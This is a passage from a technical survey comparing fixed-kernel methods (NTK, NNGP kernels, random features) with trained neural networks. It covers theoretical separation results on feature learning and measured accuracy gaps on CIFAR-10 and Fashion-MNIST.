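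A shortage of features does not explain this, since a single hidden layer with 128 channels in and 128 out has 147,456 weights, and so as many gradient features, for 10,000 training images. But the features are not independent draws. They all come from the same 128 channels per layer, so the kernel's random error is nearer to $1/\sqrt{128}$, or 9%, than to $1/\sqrt{147{,}456}$. For fully connected networks, Arora and colleagues' theorem on how close the two kernels are requires a width that grows as $L^6/\epsilon^4$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $\epsilon$ sets the permitted error. That bound is surely pessimistic, but 128 is far below it. An error of 9% would do most harm in a pooled kernel, where the differences between images are small compared with what they share.

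This account does not explain some results in the table. At depth 21 the pooled random features recover to 91% with the same number of channels as before. The exact pooled kernel at depth 3 gets only 71% on two classes, although the same kind of kernel gets 70% on all ten, a much harder task. Poor conditioning or rounding could produce such jumps, but Arora and colleagues give no explanation. The collapse at depths 4 to 11 may also be partly numerical, in which case some of the random feature models would recover with more accurate arithmetic and no extra channels.

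These gradients are still the right baseline for a trained network with 128 channels, if the solve is accurate. They are misleading as a substitute for the infinite-width kernel, or as a baseline for wider networks, such as the 1,024-channel networks that Arora and colleagues trained.

A poorly trained network distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. In the ten-class experiments, Arora and colleagues could not train their depth-3 network, which had no pooling, to full training accuracy within 3,000 passes through the data at any of the three learning rates they tried. Its test accuracy was 60%, compared with 64% for its exact kernel. The network's lower accuracy at that depth may be due more to the optimiser than to the features.

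## Mathematical proofs of what fixed features cannot learn efficiently

For some targets, a large gap between fixed-feature models and trained networks would remain even after better solvers and better training removed the distortions described so far. Researchers have proved that fixed-feature models need far more examples, or far more features, than a trained network to learn certain functions, even with a perfectly fitted readout. In nearly all of these functions, the label depends on a few hidden directions in a high-dimensional input. Training can align a network's inner weights with those directions, whereas a fixed-feature model fits only its readout.

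### A single neuron

In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) study how many random features it takes to reproduce one ReLU neuron. They start with an easier target, the linear function $w^*\cdot x$ with $\|w^*\|=1$, and use $m$ random linear functions $w_i\cdot x$ as features. Any weighted sum of these features is a linear function whose weight vector lies in the span of the $w_i$. If $m$ is at most half the input dimension $d$, $w^*$ almost always has a large component outside that span, and the mean squared error on Gaussian inputs is at least 1/4. Ordinary linear regression on the raw input can represent the target exactly.

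For a ReLU neuron the price is exponential. The target is $\sigma(w^*\cdot x+b^*)$, where $w^*$ has length $d^3$ and the offset $b^*$ is at most $6d^4+1$ in size. The model is a weighted sum $\sum_i u_i f_i(x)$ of $m$ features whose distribution does not depend on the target. If the mean squared error is 1/50 or less, then with high probability

$$m\cdot\max_i|u_i| \;\ge\; \frac{e^{cd}}{200\,d^4}$$

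for some constant $c>0$. Either the number of features or the largest coefficient must grow exponentially with the dimension. When the features come from an untrained network of any depth whose first layer is a random linear map, this holds for every direction of $w^*$. For arbitrary features, including the similarities $k(x,x_i)$ in a kernel method, it holds for at least one $w^*$.

The proof uses waves of the form $\psi(w\cdot x)$, where $\psi$ is a zigzag function and $w$ is a random vector of length $d$. Each wave goes up and down many times over the range of typical inputs. Two waves in different random directions are almost uncorrelated, and a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many such directions. No single function can correlate noticeably with more than a few of these waves, so the correlation between any given feature and a randomly chosen wave is exponentially small.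 A weighted sum of features can match the wave only if $m\cdot\max_i|u_i|$ is large enough to compensate. But the wave is itself a sum of $6d^2+1$ ReLU neurons that share the direction $w$ and differ in their offsets. If random features could approximate each of these neurons, they could approximate the sum, so there must be at least one neuron that they cannot approximate unless $m\cdot\max_i|u_i|$ is large.

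The theorem rules out nearly exact approximations of the neuron, but it does not rule out rough ones. The neuron's weights have length $d^3$, so its output varies on a scale of $d^3$. Dividing everything by $d^3$ gives an equivalent result for a neuron with unit-length weights and a squared error of $1/(50d^6)$, which is $2\times10^{-14}$ for $d=100$. Yehudai and Shamir conjecture, but do not prove, that the condition on the coefficients is unnecessary.

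They also prove that stochastic gradient descent on a wide enough network learns any polynomial of bounded degree. The proof relies only on the random initial features. It requires a width that is polynomial in $d$ for a fixed degree but very large, at least of order $(12d)^{48}$ for quadratics.

### One polynomial degree at a time

Ghorbani and colleagues give a much sharper account of what a kernel learns from a given number of examples. Their theorem covers kernels of the form $k(x,x')=h(x\cdot x'/d)$, which do not change when one rotates all the inputs together. On inputs of equal length, the NNGP kernel and the NTK of any fully connected network are of this kind. The target can be any function. One splits it into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, chosen so that the parts are uncorrelated. Suppose first that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions.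 If the number of examples $n$ lies well between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, then

$$\text{test error} \;\approx\; \|f_{>\ell}\|^2 ,$$

where $f_{>\ell}$ is the part of the target above degree $\ell$. Kernel regression learns everything up to degree $\ell$ and nothing beyond it, for any penalty up to constant size.

There are about $d^\ell/\ell!$ independent polynomials of degree $\ell$ in $d$ variables. A rotation-invariant kernel treats all directions alike, so it gives these polynomials the same eigenvalue, of order $1/d^\ell$. On $n$ examples, the matching eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are about $n/d^\ell$. The kernel's higher-degree terms are close to zero between different examples but add a constant to the diagonal, which acts as an extra ridge penalty. Ridge regression fits a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the target's degree-$\ell$ part, where $s\approx n/d^\ell$ and $\lambda$ includes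 this extra penalty. The fraction is therefore close to 1 when $n$ is much larger than $d^\ell$ and close to 0 when $n$ is much smaller.

A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ numbers. A kernel would then need about $3{,}072^2$, or 9.4 million, examples to learn quadratic terms and about 29 billion to learn cubic terms. With 50,000 images, it could learn only the linear part.

How much error this leaves depends on the target. For a ReLU neuron with unit-length weights and no offset, the linear part accounts for 73% of the variance, the quadratic part for 23%, and all higher degrees together for 3%. Kernel regression with many more than $d$ but far fewer than $d^2$ examples therefore leaves 27% of the variance unexplained, and with many more than $d^2$ examples it leaves at most 3%. A kernel can thus learn these targets fairly well from a polynomial number of examples, even though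 copying them exactly takes exponentially many random features.

### Effective dimension

Real images are not evenly spread, as the theorem assumes inputs to be. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 small grey pictures of clothing with $d=784$ pixels each. Because 60,000 is far below $d^2$, which is about 615,000, the theorem predicts that a kernel would learn only the linear part of the target. But Ghorbani and colleagues found that kernels beat a linear fit on these pictures and came close to a trained network.

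Their explanation is that images vary much more in some directions than in others, and that the directions with the most variation are also the ones that matter for the label. They capture this in the *spiked covariates model*. Each input has $d_0$ signal coordinates, which determine the label, and $d-d_0$ noise coordinates, which have no influence on it. The standard deviation of a signal coordinate is $r$ times that of a noise coordinate, with $r\ge1$. The theorem still holds if one replaces $d$ by the *effective dimension*

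$$d_{\text{eff}} = \max\big(d_0,\; d/r^2\big).$$

When $d_0$ is much smaller than $d$, an input's total variance is about $r^2d_0+d$, and each signal direction contributes $r^2$ of it. Dividing the total by $r^2$ gives $d_0+d/r^2$, which is within a factor of two of $d_{\text{eff}}$, so the effective dimension is roughly the number of signal directions needed to make up all of the input's variance. A rotation-invariant kernel responds to directions in proportion to their variance, so a strong signal direction has a large eigenvalue and can be learned from few examples.

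For $d=3{,}072$ and $d_0=50$, the orders of magnitude are:

| Variance ratio $r^2$ | Effective dimension | Examples for quadratic terms | Examples for cubic terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,072 | 9.4 million | 29 billion |
| 10 | 307 | 94,000 | 29 million |
| 30 | 102 | 10,500 | 1.1 million |
| 62 or more | 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 |

In the last row, the kernel performs about as well as it would without the noise coordinates, so a network has little to gain by finding the signal directions.

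The effective dimension also determines how wide a finite baseline must be. A random feature model needs many more than $d_{\text{eff}}^{\ell}$ neurons to represent polynomials of degree $\ell$, while the inner-weight part of the linearised network needs only more than $d_{\text{eff}}^{\ell-1}$. However, each neuron in the linearised network has $d$ parameters. When $d_{\text{eff}}$ is far below $d$, most of those parameters are useless, so the random feature model fits better at an equal parameter count.

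For the fully trained network, Ghorbani and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed depends only on $d_0$, not on $r$. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. Their simulations give some evidence about training. With 1,024 input dimensions, 16 of them signal, and a polynomial target of degree four, a network with 4,096 neurons had a much lower test error than NTK regression. The kernel's learning curves for different values of $r$ nearly coincided when plotted against $\log n/\log d_{\text{eff}}$. The network's error also rose as the signal weakened, though more slowly than the kernel's, and Ghorbani and colleagues have no explanation for this.

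### Adding noise to Fashion-MNIST

The theory can be tested on real images. If kernels do well because the input varies mostly in the relevant directions, adding variation in irrelevant directions should hurt them much more than it hurts a network.

Ghorbani and colleagues added noise to the high spatial frequencies, which describe fine detail, in Fashion-MNIST's training and test pictures. They left unchanged a low-frequency region that describes broad shapes and holds over 95% of the dataset's variation. They then compared a two-layer network of 4,096 neurons with its linearisation, a random feature model of 321,126 neurons (about the same number of parameters), and the two infinite-width kernels. All of these had similar accuracy on clean pictures. As the noise grew, the accuracy of every fixed-feature model fell rapidly. The trained network also lost accuracy, but ended up much more accurate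 than the others.

The finite baselines were fitted by gradient steps in this experiment, so they could have suffered from incomplete training. But the kernel regressions were solved directly, and their performance declined in the same way.

A similar test used 10,000 grayscale CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and cats. The network led NTK regression by 0.6 percentage points on clean images and by 4.5 points when the noise was three times as large as the image. Another experiment replaced the *low* frequencies with random noise of the same mean and covariance, so that the strongest directions carried no information about the label. Kernels again fell behind much faster on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 experiment compared a five-layer convolutional network with its own NTK.

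These experiments support the proposed mechanism, but they create most of the gap that they measure. In the high-frequency test, anyone who knew where the noise was could filter it out and would probably restore much of the kernel's accuracy. The network's advantage is that it can learn from the labels which directions to ignore. (Kernel methods can also estimate the relevant directions from labels, as *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves, but the kernel is then no longer fixed.)

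### Parities and staircases

The XOR label of the four-point example is a *parity*, a product of coordinates that are each $+1$ or $-1$. Parities give a short proof that fixed features can require many examples. Suppose the label is the product of three out of $d$ coordinates, and which three is unknown in advance. For $d=100$ there are 161,700 possible triples, and their products are all uncorrelated. Kernel regression on $n$ examples returns a weighted sum of the $n$ functions $k(x,x_i)$, which do not depend on the labels. Weighted sums of these $n$ functions can capture at most a fraction $n/161{,}700$ of the label's variance, averaged over the triples. Explaining half of the variance on average therefore takes at least 80,850 examples.

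This argument applies to every fixed kernel, whether or not it is rotation-invariant, and to kernels that depend on the training inputs but not the labels. It has to average over the triples because a kernel built around the correct triple would learn the target from a single example.

Trained networks do not automatically do better. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three hidden coordinates:

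$$h_1 = z_1z_2z_3, \qquad h_2 = z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 .$$

Any model that is linear in fixed features needs on the order of $d^3$ examples to learn either $h_1$ or $h_2$. A two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent can learn $h_2$ from a number of examples proportional to $d$, but it cannot learn $h_1$ from that few.

The difference comes from which correlations affect the gradient early in training. The gradient for a neuron's weight on coordinate $x_i$ is proportional to the average of $y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x_i$. While all the weights are near zero, $\sigma'(w\cdot x)$ is almost constant, so the gradient depends only on the correlation between the label and $x_i$. In $h_2$, only $z_1$ correlates with the label, so its weight grows first. Then $\sigma'(w\cdot x)$ varies with $z_1$, and the gradient also depends on the average of $z_1x_iy$. The term $z_1z_2$ makes this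 average nonzero for $x_i = z_2$, so the weight on $z_2$ grows next, followed by the weight on $z_3$. In $h_1$, no single coordinate or pair correlates with the label, so no weight starts to grow in this way.

The *merged-staircase property* generalises this. A function has it if one can order its product terms so that each adds at most one new coordinate. The function $z_1+z_1z_2+z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3$ has the property, while $z_1+z_1z_2+z_3z_4$ does not, because its last term adds two. Abbe and colleagues study a network trained on each example once and scaled so that its features change during training. They prove that the property is necessary for learning with order $d$ examples, and sufficient for almost all choices of the coefficients. If the number of hidden coordinates grows slowly with $d$, the network still needs only a polynomial number of examples, while every model with fixed features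 needs a number that grows faster than any polynomial in $d$.

An earlier separation by Amit Daniely and Eran Malach showed gradient descent learning a parity. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) point out in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* that this result relied on an unbalanced input distribution, which pushed the gradient towards the right coordinates. On balanced inputs, a pure parity of many coordinates is hard for both kernels and networks, so a small gap between them can also mean that both have failed.

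### What one gradient step achieves

The staircase argument follows training over many steps, but much of the benefit can come from the first. The usual test case is a *single-index* target, $f(x)=g(\beta\cdot x)$, which depends on the input only through one hidden direction $\beta$. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) studies the limit where the number of examples, the dimension and the width grow in proportion. In this limit, random features, the NTK and other rotation-invariant kernels cannot beat the best linear function, which agrees with the theorem of Ghorbani and colleagues for $\ell=1$.

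They then take one gradient step on the inner weights, freeze them again, and fit the readout by ridge regression on fresh examples. The gradient turns out to be very simple. Up to a small error, every neuron moves along the same vector,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i ,$$

by an amount proportional to its readout weight. This average of the inputs, weighted by their labels, is an estimate of $\beta$ as long as the target has a linear part.

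The outcome depends on the step size. After a small step, the features are better than the random ones, but the fitted model still cannot beat the best linear function, and the benefit disappears as the width grows relative to the dimension. A step larger by a factor of order $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the width, changes each neuron's output by about as much as its initial size. Each neuron then responds strongly to $\beta\cdot x$, and the readout can combine neurons into a nonlinear function of $\beta\cdot x$. When the neurons and the target both use the error function erf (an S-shaped curve), the test error falls to order $d/n$. With the same data, a fixed kernel's test error would remain above that of the best linear function.

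Ba and colleagues prove this only for certain pairs of neuron and target functions, and expect most targets to need more than one step. The fresh examples also matter, because they keep the new features independent of the data used for the readout.

Damian and colleagues handle polynomials of degree $p$ that depend on $q$ hidden directions. They subtract the linear part of the labels, take one large step on the inner weights, and then train only the readout. The weight decay in that step exactly cancels the random starting weights, so only the gradient remains. With the linear part gone, the gradient for a neuron with initial weights $w_j$ is approximately a multiple of $Hw_j$, where $H$ is the target's average matrix of second derivatives. The target does not change outside the hidden directions, so $H$ maps every random vector into their span. The number of examples needed is of order

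$$d^2q + d\,q^p \quad\text{instead of}\quad d^p .$$

For $d=1{,}000$, two hidden directions and degree four, this is about 2 million examples instead of $10^{12}$, ignoring constants. The learned features can also be reused for a new polynomial of the same degree on the same hidden directions. Retraining the readout then takes on the order of $q^p$ examples, which is 16 here and does not depend on $d$. Measuring the gap only on the original task would not capture this benefit.

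The proof requires $H$ to cover all the hidden directions. Damian and colleagues give a partly heuristic argument that, without this condition, some polynomials of a single direction require roughly $d^{p/2}$ examples. That bound applies to learners that use the labels only through their correlations with other functions. Transforming the labels first, for instance by squaring them, can avoid the bound. According to *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026), efficient algorithms can learn polynomial single-index targets with close to the minimum possible number of examples. For harder targets, no earlier proof for gradient-trained networks had matched the known lower bounds.

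For typical single-index targets, the minimum number of samples is proportional to $d$, according to the literature summary in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026). Whether training succeeds then depends on the ratio of samples to $d$. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) predicts the threshold ratio for gradient descent and compares it with simulations of a single neuron learning the target $(\beta\cdot x)^2$, which has no linear part to reveal the direction $\beta$.

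### Hidden directions that change with every task

Two papers from the summer and autumn of 2026 extend these results to other kinds of training. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) studies in-context learning, in which a pretrained model infers a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Each task has its own hidden direction. Both of the paper's models have one layer of linear attention, which adds up the examples' labels, weighted by each example's similarity to the new input. The kernel learner applies a fixed nonlinear feature map before the attention, while the feature learner applies attention to the raw inputs and passes the result through a learned curve.

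The kernel learner needs on the order of $d^k$ examples in its context to recover the degree-$k$ part of the target, while the feature learner needs on the order of $d$ to recover all degrees together. For each task, the feature learner computes the same label-weighted average of inputs that appears in the first gradient step of Ba and colleagues. When the target's variance is three quarters linear and one quarter quadratic, and the context has $32d$ examples, the formulas for unlimited pretraining and large $d$ give an error of 0.28 for the kernel learner and 0.05 for the feature learner. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

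At finite size the result can reverse. Gu and colleagues trained a feature learner and a kernel learner on 24 tasks in 32 dimensions with 1.2 million prompts. On new tasks the feature learner's error was 0.354 and the kernel learner's was 0.657. On the 24 training tasks the kernel learner did slightly better, with an error of 0.037 against 0.046, because its many more parameters helped it memorise them. Part of the feature learner's lead comes from having the same form as the target, a single projection followed by a curve, and would not carry over to targets of another form.

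*The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) studies a wide two-layer network trained by gradient descent with added noise, whose strength is called the *temperature*. The neurons stay spread out in all directions at high temperature, but at low temperature they cluster around the hidden directions, even though the noise tends to spread them out. The squared error is then of order $d/n$ for one hidden direction and $Md/n$ for $M$ of them, up to logarithmic factors. A kernel built from random neurons of the same kind has an error of at least order $d^{s}/n$, where $s$ is the lowest nonzero degree in the neuron function's polynomial expansion. With $s=3$ and $d=100$, this rate is 10,000 times the network's rate for one hidden direction.

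These rates describe the end point of training and hold only when the neurons use the same nonlinear function as the target. Shang and colleagues give counterexamples in which the functions differ and the advantage does not hold. They also propose a definition of feature learning in which the kernel must change during training, the target must end up mostly within a few leading eigenfunctions of the new kernel, and the readout must benefit from this. A network that changes its features while memorising shuffled labels would meet only the first condition.

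### From the theorems to real images

Most of these proofs describe feature learning as the search for one small set of directions. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) constructs data for which one such set is not enough. The inputs fall into $K$ clusters, and the label depends on a different direction in each. Each direction matters in some cluster, so a model cannot discard any of them entirely. The paper proves lower bounds for kernels and for recursive feature machines, a kernel method that learns a single set of important directions. A network can succeed by reserving some neurons for each cluster. The paper proves that the network with the lowest training loss under a limit on its weights succeeds, but not that gradient descent would find it.

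Photographs of animals and vehicles may well resemble this more than they resemble a single-index target. Ghorbani and colleagues call their spiked model "highly stylized" and expect the low-dimensional structure of real images to be nonlinear.

The restriction to rotation-invariant kernels also matters for images. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves such a kernel's predictions exactly the same, so the kernel cannot use information about which pixels are neighbours. Convolutional kernels do use this information, and they are the strongest fixed kernels on CIFAR-10. The degree-by-degree theorem does not apply to them. The counting argument for parities does apply, but it concerns labels that are products of three arbitrary pixels, and image labels do not have that form.

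Even where a theorem applies, it gives the order of growth without the constants, so one cannot calculate from $d_{\text{eff}}^2$ how many percentage points a kernel will lose at 50,000 images. Measured data-scaling exponents are a different quantity from these growth rates. The bounds are also for squared error, while image benchmarks count wrong classes, and a model can miss much of the target function and still rank the right class first. On the clean airplane and cat images, the gap was 0.6 points, even though the theory covers pairs like a fully connected network and its rotation-invariant kernel.

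## Networks against their own kernels on CIFAR-10 and other small-image benchmarks

The theorems do not predict how many percentage points of accuracy a kernel will lose to a trained network on real images, so researchers have measured the gap directly. They compare the test accuracy of a network and a kernel that have the same architecture and are fitted to the same images. Most of this work uses CIFAR-10, which has ten equally sized classes, so guessing scores 10%. The gap depends strongly on the architecture. It also depends on the training procedure, since many training choices can raise the network's accuracy without improving its features.

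### The first exact comparison

Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the exact NTK of a convolutional network with global average pooling, which earlier researchers had thought infeasible for a dataset as large as CIFAR-10. They then trained the matching networks, with 1,024 channels per layer, to minimise squared error. To keep the comparison fair, they left out data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), weight decay (shrinking the weights slightly at every step) and batch normalisation (rescaling each layer's outputs during training).

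| Depth | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel reached 77.4% accuracy, about ten points more than any earlier kernel fixed in advance of the data. The network of the same depth scored 5.5 points higher than this kernel, and the best network of any depth scored 6.3 points higher. Without pooling, the kernel was more accurate than the network at depths 3 to 6 and less accurate at depths 11 and 21.

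Depth affects the kernels' accuracy much less. Between depths 4 and 21, each type of kernel varies by no more than two points, while the network without pooling gains 15. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits. One benefit is that a finite network can change its features. They multiplied the network's output by 0.05, which encouraged this change because the weights then have to move up to twenty times as far to fit the labels.

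### Three architectures side by side

Lee and colleagues ran a larger controlled study with three architectures. One was a fully connected network of three layers with 2,048 neurons each. The other two were convolutional networks of eight layers with 512 channels each, one with a separate readout weight for every image position and one with global average pooling. They first trained a plain version of each network with a small constant learning rate, squared error and no regularisation. They then added common training techniques, individually and in combination.

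They also trained every network in two parameterisations. The NTK parameterisation divides each layer's weights by the square root of the preceding layer's width when computing the output, and the standard one omits this factor. Both can represent the same functions, but the strength of gradient descent and weight decay on each layer differs between them.

The table gives test accuracy for whichever parameterisation did better. The regularised networks use weight decay, a larger learning rate and early stopping, and the augmented networks also train on randomly flipped and cropped images. Adlam and colleagues obtained the augmented results for the first two kernels by fitting each kernel to twenty altered copies of the training set.

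| Architecture | NTK | NNGP kernel | Plain network | Regularised network | Augmented kernel | Augmented network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.3% | 58.6% | 47.8% | 55.4% | 64.1% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 66.8% | 66.7% | 60.7% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 77.0% | 78.0% | 80.6% | 83.0% | 84.8% | 86.7% |

The fully connected kernel beats its network by 11 points and the unpooled convolutional kernel beats its network by 6, while the pooled network beats its kernel by almost 3. This comparison favours the kernels, because Lee and colleagues tuned each kernel's penalty on validation images but gave these networks no regularisation. With regularisation, the unpooled convolutional network instead beats its kernel by almost 11 points, and the pooled network's lead grows to 5.

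The fully connected network still trails its kernel by 3 points, but this gap depends on the loss function. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the regularised network reached 59.0%, about level with the kernel. So without augmentation, fully connected kernels match or beat their networks, and pooled convolutional networks beat their kernels. For convolutional networks without pooling, whether the network or the kernel is more accurate depends on the training.

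### Averaging over random starts

The randomness of the starting weights adds to a single network's test error but not to that of an infinite-width kernel, which gives the kernel an advantage that has nothing to do with features. Lee and colleagues measured it by *ensembling*, which means training the same network from many random starts, 64 in this case, and averaging the predictions. They also ensembled linearised networks. These are their results for the NTK parameterisation:

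| Architecture | One linearised network | One trained network | Linearised ensemble | Trained ensemble | NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 48.6% | 46.2% | 58.0% | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 55.9% | 60.7% | 65.5% | 71.3% | 66.8% |
| Convolutional, pooling | about 69%, training unfinished | 80.6% | not available | 85.2% | 77.0% |

In the fully connected case, a single linearised network scores almost ten points below the infinite-width kernel, although neither can learn features. Averaging the predictions of linearised networks with different random initialisations removes nearly all of the difference, so the difference came from the initialisation. Averaging also improves the trained networks, whose ensemble matches both the linearised ensemble and the kernel. The single trained network's poor result is therefore no evidence that training damaged its features.

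For the convolutional network without pooling, the choice of baseline determines whether training the features appears to help. A single trained network scores 6 points below the infinite-width NTK, which suggests that training the features hurt, but 5 points above its own linearisation, which suggests that it helped. The ensembles support the second conclusion, because the trained ensemble beats the linearised one by 6 points and the NTK by 4.5.

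With pooling, a single trained network beats the NTK by less than 4 points, but an ensemble beats it by 8 because averaging reduces the error from random initialization.

Subtracting the untrained network's output, a remedy that needs less compute, raised the fully connected network from 47.8% to 53.2% in the standard parameterisation, but the pooled network by only one percentage point. Lee and colleagues calculate that little randomness from the starting weights remains in pooled networks, which would explain why both remedies help them less.

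### Doubts about whether the NTK describes its network

In theory, a wide enough network with gentle training makes the same predictions as regression with its NTK. Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, tested this equivalence on artificial data and concluded that it does not hold well in practice. They drew 1,000 random inputs with 15 coordinates each and generated the labels from a Gaussian process whose covariance was an NTK. They trained on two thirds of the data and repeated the experiment 50 times.

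Networks with one and two hidden layers of 10,000 neurons had average root-mean-square errors of 0.207 and 0.192. The NNGP kernels and most versions of the NTK had errors of about 0.063. Adding the second layer reduced the network's error by 7% but did not noticeably improve any of these kernels. A Laplace kernel, which has no connection to neural networks, had an error of 0.104.

The labels came from an NTK, so regression with that kernel was the best possible predictor, and any departure from it would predict worse. The theorem of Arora and colleagues assumes that training continues until the network fits the data, but Liu and colleagues stopped after 3,000 or 6,000 passes. Gradient descent learns the directions with small kernel eigenvalues last, so the networks may not have finished learning them. The theorem also requires the network's initial output to be close to zero, which Liu and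 colleagues do not list among its assumptions.

They also argue that the NNGP kernel should not have matched the NTK because it describes untrained networks, but regression with the NNGP kernel does learn from the data, since it corresponds to fitting the readout. A tie between the two kernels means only that also fitting the other layers, in the linear approximation, did not improve performance on this task.

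The ensembles give a more direct test on real images. The average of 64 fully connected networks had almost exactly the same accuracy as the NTK, as the theory predicts, although equal accuracy does not prove that their predictions agree on each image. The convolutional ensembles were clearly more accurate than their NTKs, so at 512 channels those networks did not behave like their kernels. The finding about depth also has a parallel on CIFAR-10, where depth helped Arora and colleagues' networks much more than their kernels.

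### Learning rate, weight decay and early stopping

Some common training techniques also complicate the comparison because they improve accuracy by making the features change more. One is a larger learning rate, since a wide network stays close to its linearisation only below a critical rate. According to research that Lee and colleagues cite, a rate somewhat above this value forces the weights out of their initial region and into one where the loss is less sharply curved. In their own experiments, larger rates raised accuracy by one to two points for the fully connected and pooled networks. For the unpooled convolutional network, the gain was five points in the standard parameterisation and zero in the NTK parameterisation.

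Weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero, while the seemingly similar ridge penalty on the NTK discourages them from moving away from their starting values. Weight decay therefore gradually erases the random starting features, and a network trained with it for long enough cannot remain in the lazy regime.

Early stopping resembles a ridge penalty much more closely. Together with weight decay, it raised the accuracy of the unpooled convolutional network in the NTK parameterisation from 60.7% to 75.9%, and a larger learning rate brought it to 77.5%. Weight decay and early stopping raised the linearised version of the same network only from 55.9% to 58.5%. If they worked just by preventing overfitting, they should have helped the linearised network more. The other 12 points or so of the original network's gain probably depend on its ability to change its features.

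Lee and colleagues' results also suggest what those features contribute. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so shifting an image shifts its features in the same way. At infinite width and without pooling, this weight sharing doesn't affect the predictions, because the kernel is the same as if every position had its own weights. A finite network can benefit from weight sharing, but only if it moves far enough from the kernel regime.

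When the test images were shifted and cropped, the accuracy of a wide unpooled convolutional network fell as fast as that of a fully connected one, as though it had no shared weights. A narrower network with 128 channels and weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly. So part of what training adds in this architecture seems to be tolerance to shifts, which global average pooling builds into the pooled kernel.

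### Why the NTK often loses to the NNGP kernel

The NNGP kernel usually beat the NTK in Lee and colleagues' experiments, although it corresponds to training only the last layer. The differences were small without augmentation, at most one point in either direction, but the best result for each architecture came from an NNGP kernel. With augmentation, the NNGP kernel led by 0.9 points for the fully connected architecture, 2.7 for the convolutional one without pooling and 1.1 for the one with pooling. The NNGP kernel also tended to do better on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100.

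The pooled network's lead over both kernels therefore cannot come simply from fitting more weights. The NTK corresponds to training all of the network's weights while their effect on the output stays linear, and this brings no benefit here. The trained network's advantage must come from the nonlinear part of training, where the features change, or from some other effect that the infinite-width limit removes.

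### Whitening and a better architecture

Later work narrowed the gap by improving the kernels. One improvement was *ZCA whitening*, which rescales the images so that they vary about equally in every direction but still look like images. A small regularisation constant keeps it from amplifying directions that are almost entirely noise. Whitening uses statistics of the training images but not their labels, so the kernel depends on the data but still does not learn features for the task.

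Lee and colleagues found that whitening raised the accuracy of the pooled NNGP kernel from 78.0% to 83.5% and that of the plain pooled network, in the standard parameterisation, from 80.3% to 84.9%. This left the network 1.4 points ahead. In the fully connected case, whitening raised the kernel's accuracy by one point and lowered the network's by more than three.

In *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020) combined whitening with a better architecture. They built networks from only three operations (3 × 3 convolutions, 2 × 2 average pooling and ReLU) and derived a matching NNGP kernel by translating each operation into a calculation on similarities. With whitening and no augmentation, the kernels scored 85.8%, 86.6% and 87.5% at depths of five, seven and ten layers, and the networks 89.8%, 90.2% and 91.2%. Architectures that worked better as networks also worked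 better as kernels, and the gap stayed close to 4 points.

Without whitening, the five-layer kernel fell to 77.7% and the network only to 87.8%, widening the gap from 4 points to 10. This fits the theory of effective dimension, in which a kernel gives most weight to the directions where the inputs vary most, whether or not they matter for the label. Whitening corrects some of that imbalance in advance, while a network can correct it during training. If this explanation is right, some of the gap on unwhitened images comes from a simple kind of feature learning that preprocessing can largely replace.

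### From 90% against 96% to 91.2% against 96.0%

Shankar and colleagues are best known for reporting about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a kernel and 96% with a matching network, but the network was trained with more data augmentation. The kernel used only the training images and their mirror images, while the network also used random crops and cutout, which blanks out a patch of the image. With only mirror images added, the network scored 93.4%, which narrows the gap from about 6 points to 3.6.

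The best kernel also replaces the ReLU formula with a Gaussian function, which gained 0.7 points over the kernel that exactly matches the network. Lee and colleagues note that no finite network corresponds to this version and that its designers tuned it on the CIFAR-10 test set. One of the tuned settings mixes the true labels with the kernel's leave-one-out predictions for the training images, and Shankar and colleagues report that this gained about 0.3 points.

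Augmentation takes far more computation for kernels than for networks. A network can train on a newly altered copy of each image on every pass through the data, with little extra computation. For a kernel, every altered copy is another training example, and the number of similarities to compute grows with the square of the number of examples. Lee and colleagues avoided this by fitting a separate regression to each of 32 or 50 altered versions of the training set and averaging the predictions, although each regression uses only one version of the data.

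Adlam and colleagues put all the altered copies into a single regression. They gave each copy a random flip, a random crop and one other random change, such as a different contrast or sharpness. This expanded the training set twentyfold, to a million images, and made the matrix of similarities 400 times as large. A tuned version of the ten-layer kernel reached 91.2% accuracy, the highest published result for a pure kernel method that they knew of in March 2023.

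The next table compares the best kernels with the ten-layer network of Shankar and colleagues. In the last row, the kernel and the network used different kinds of augmentation, and only the network used cutout.

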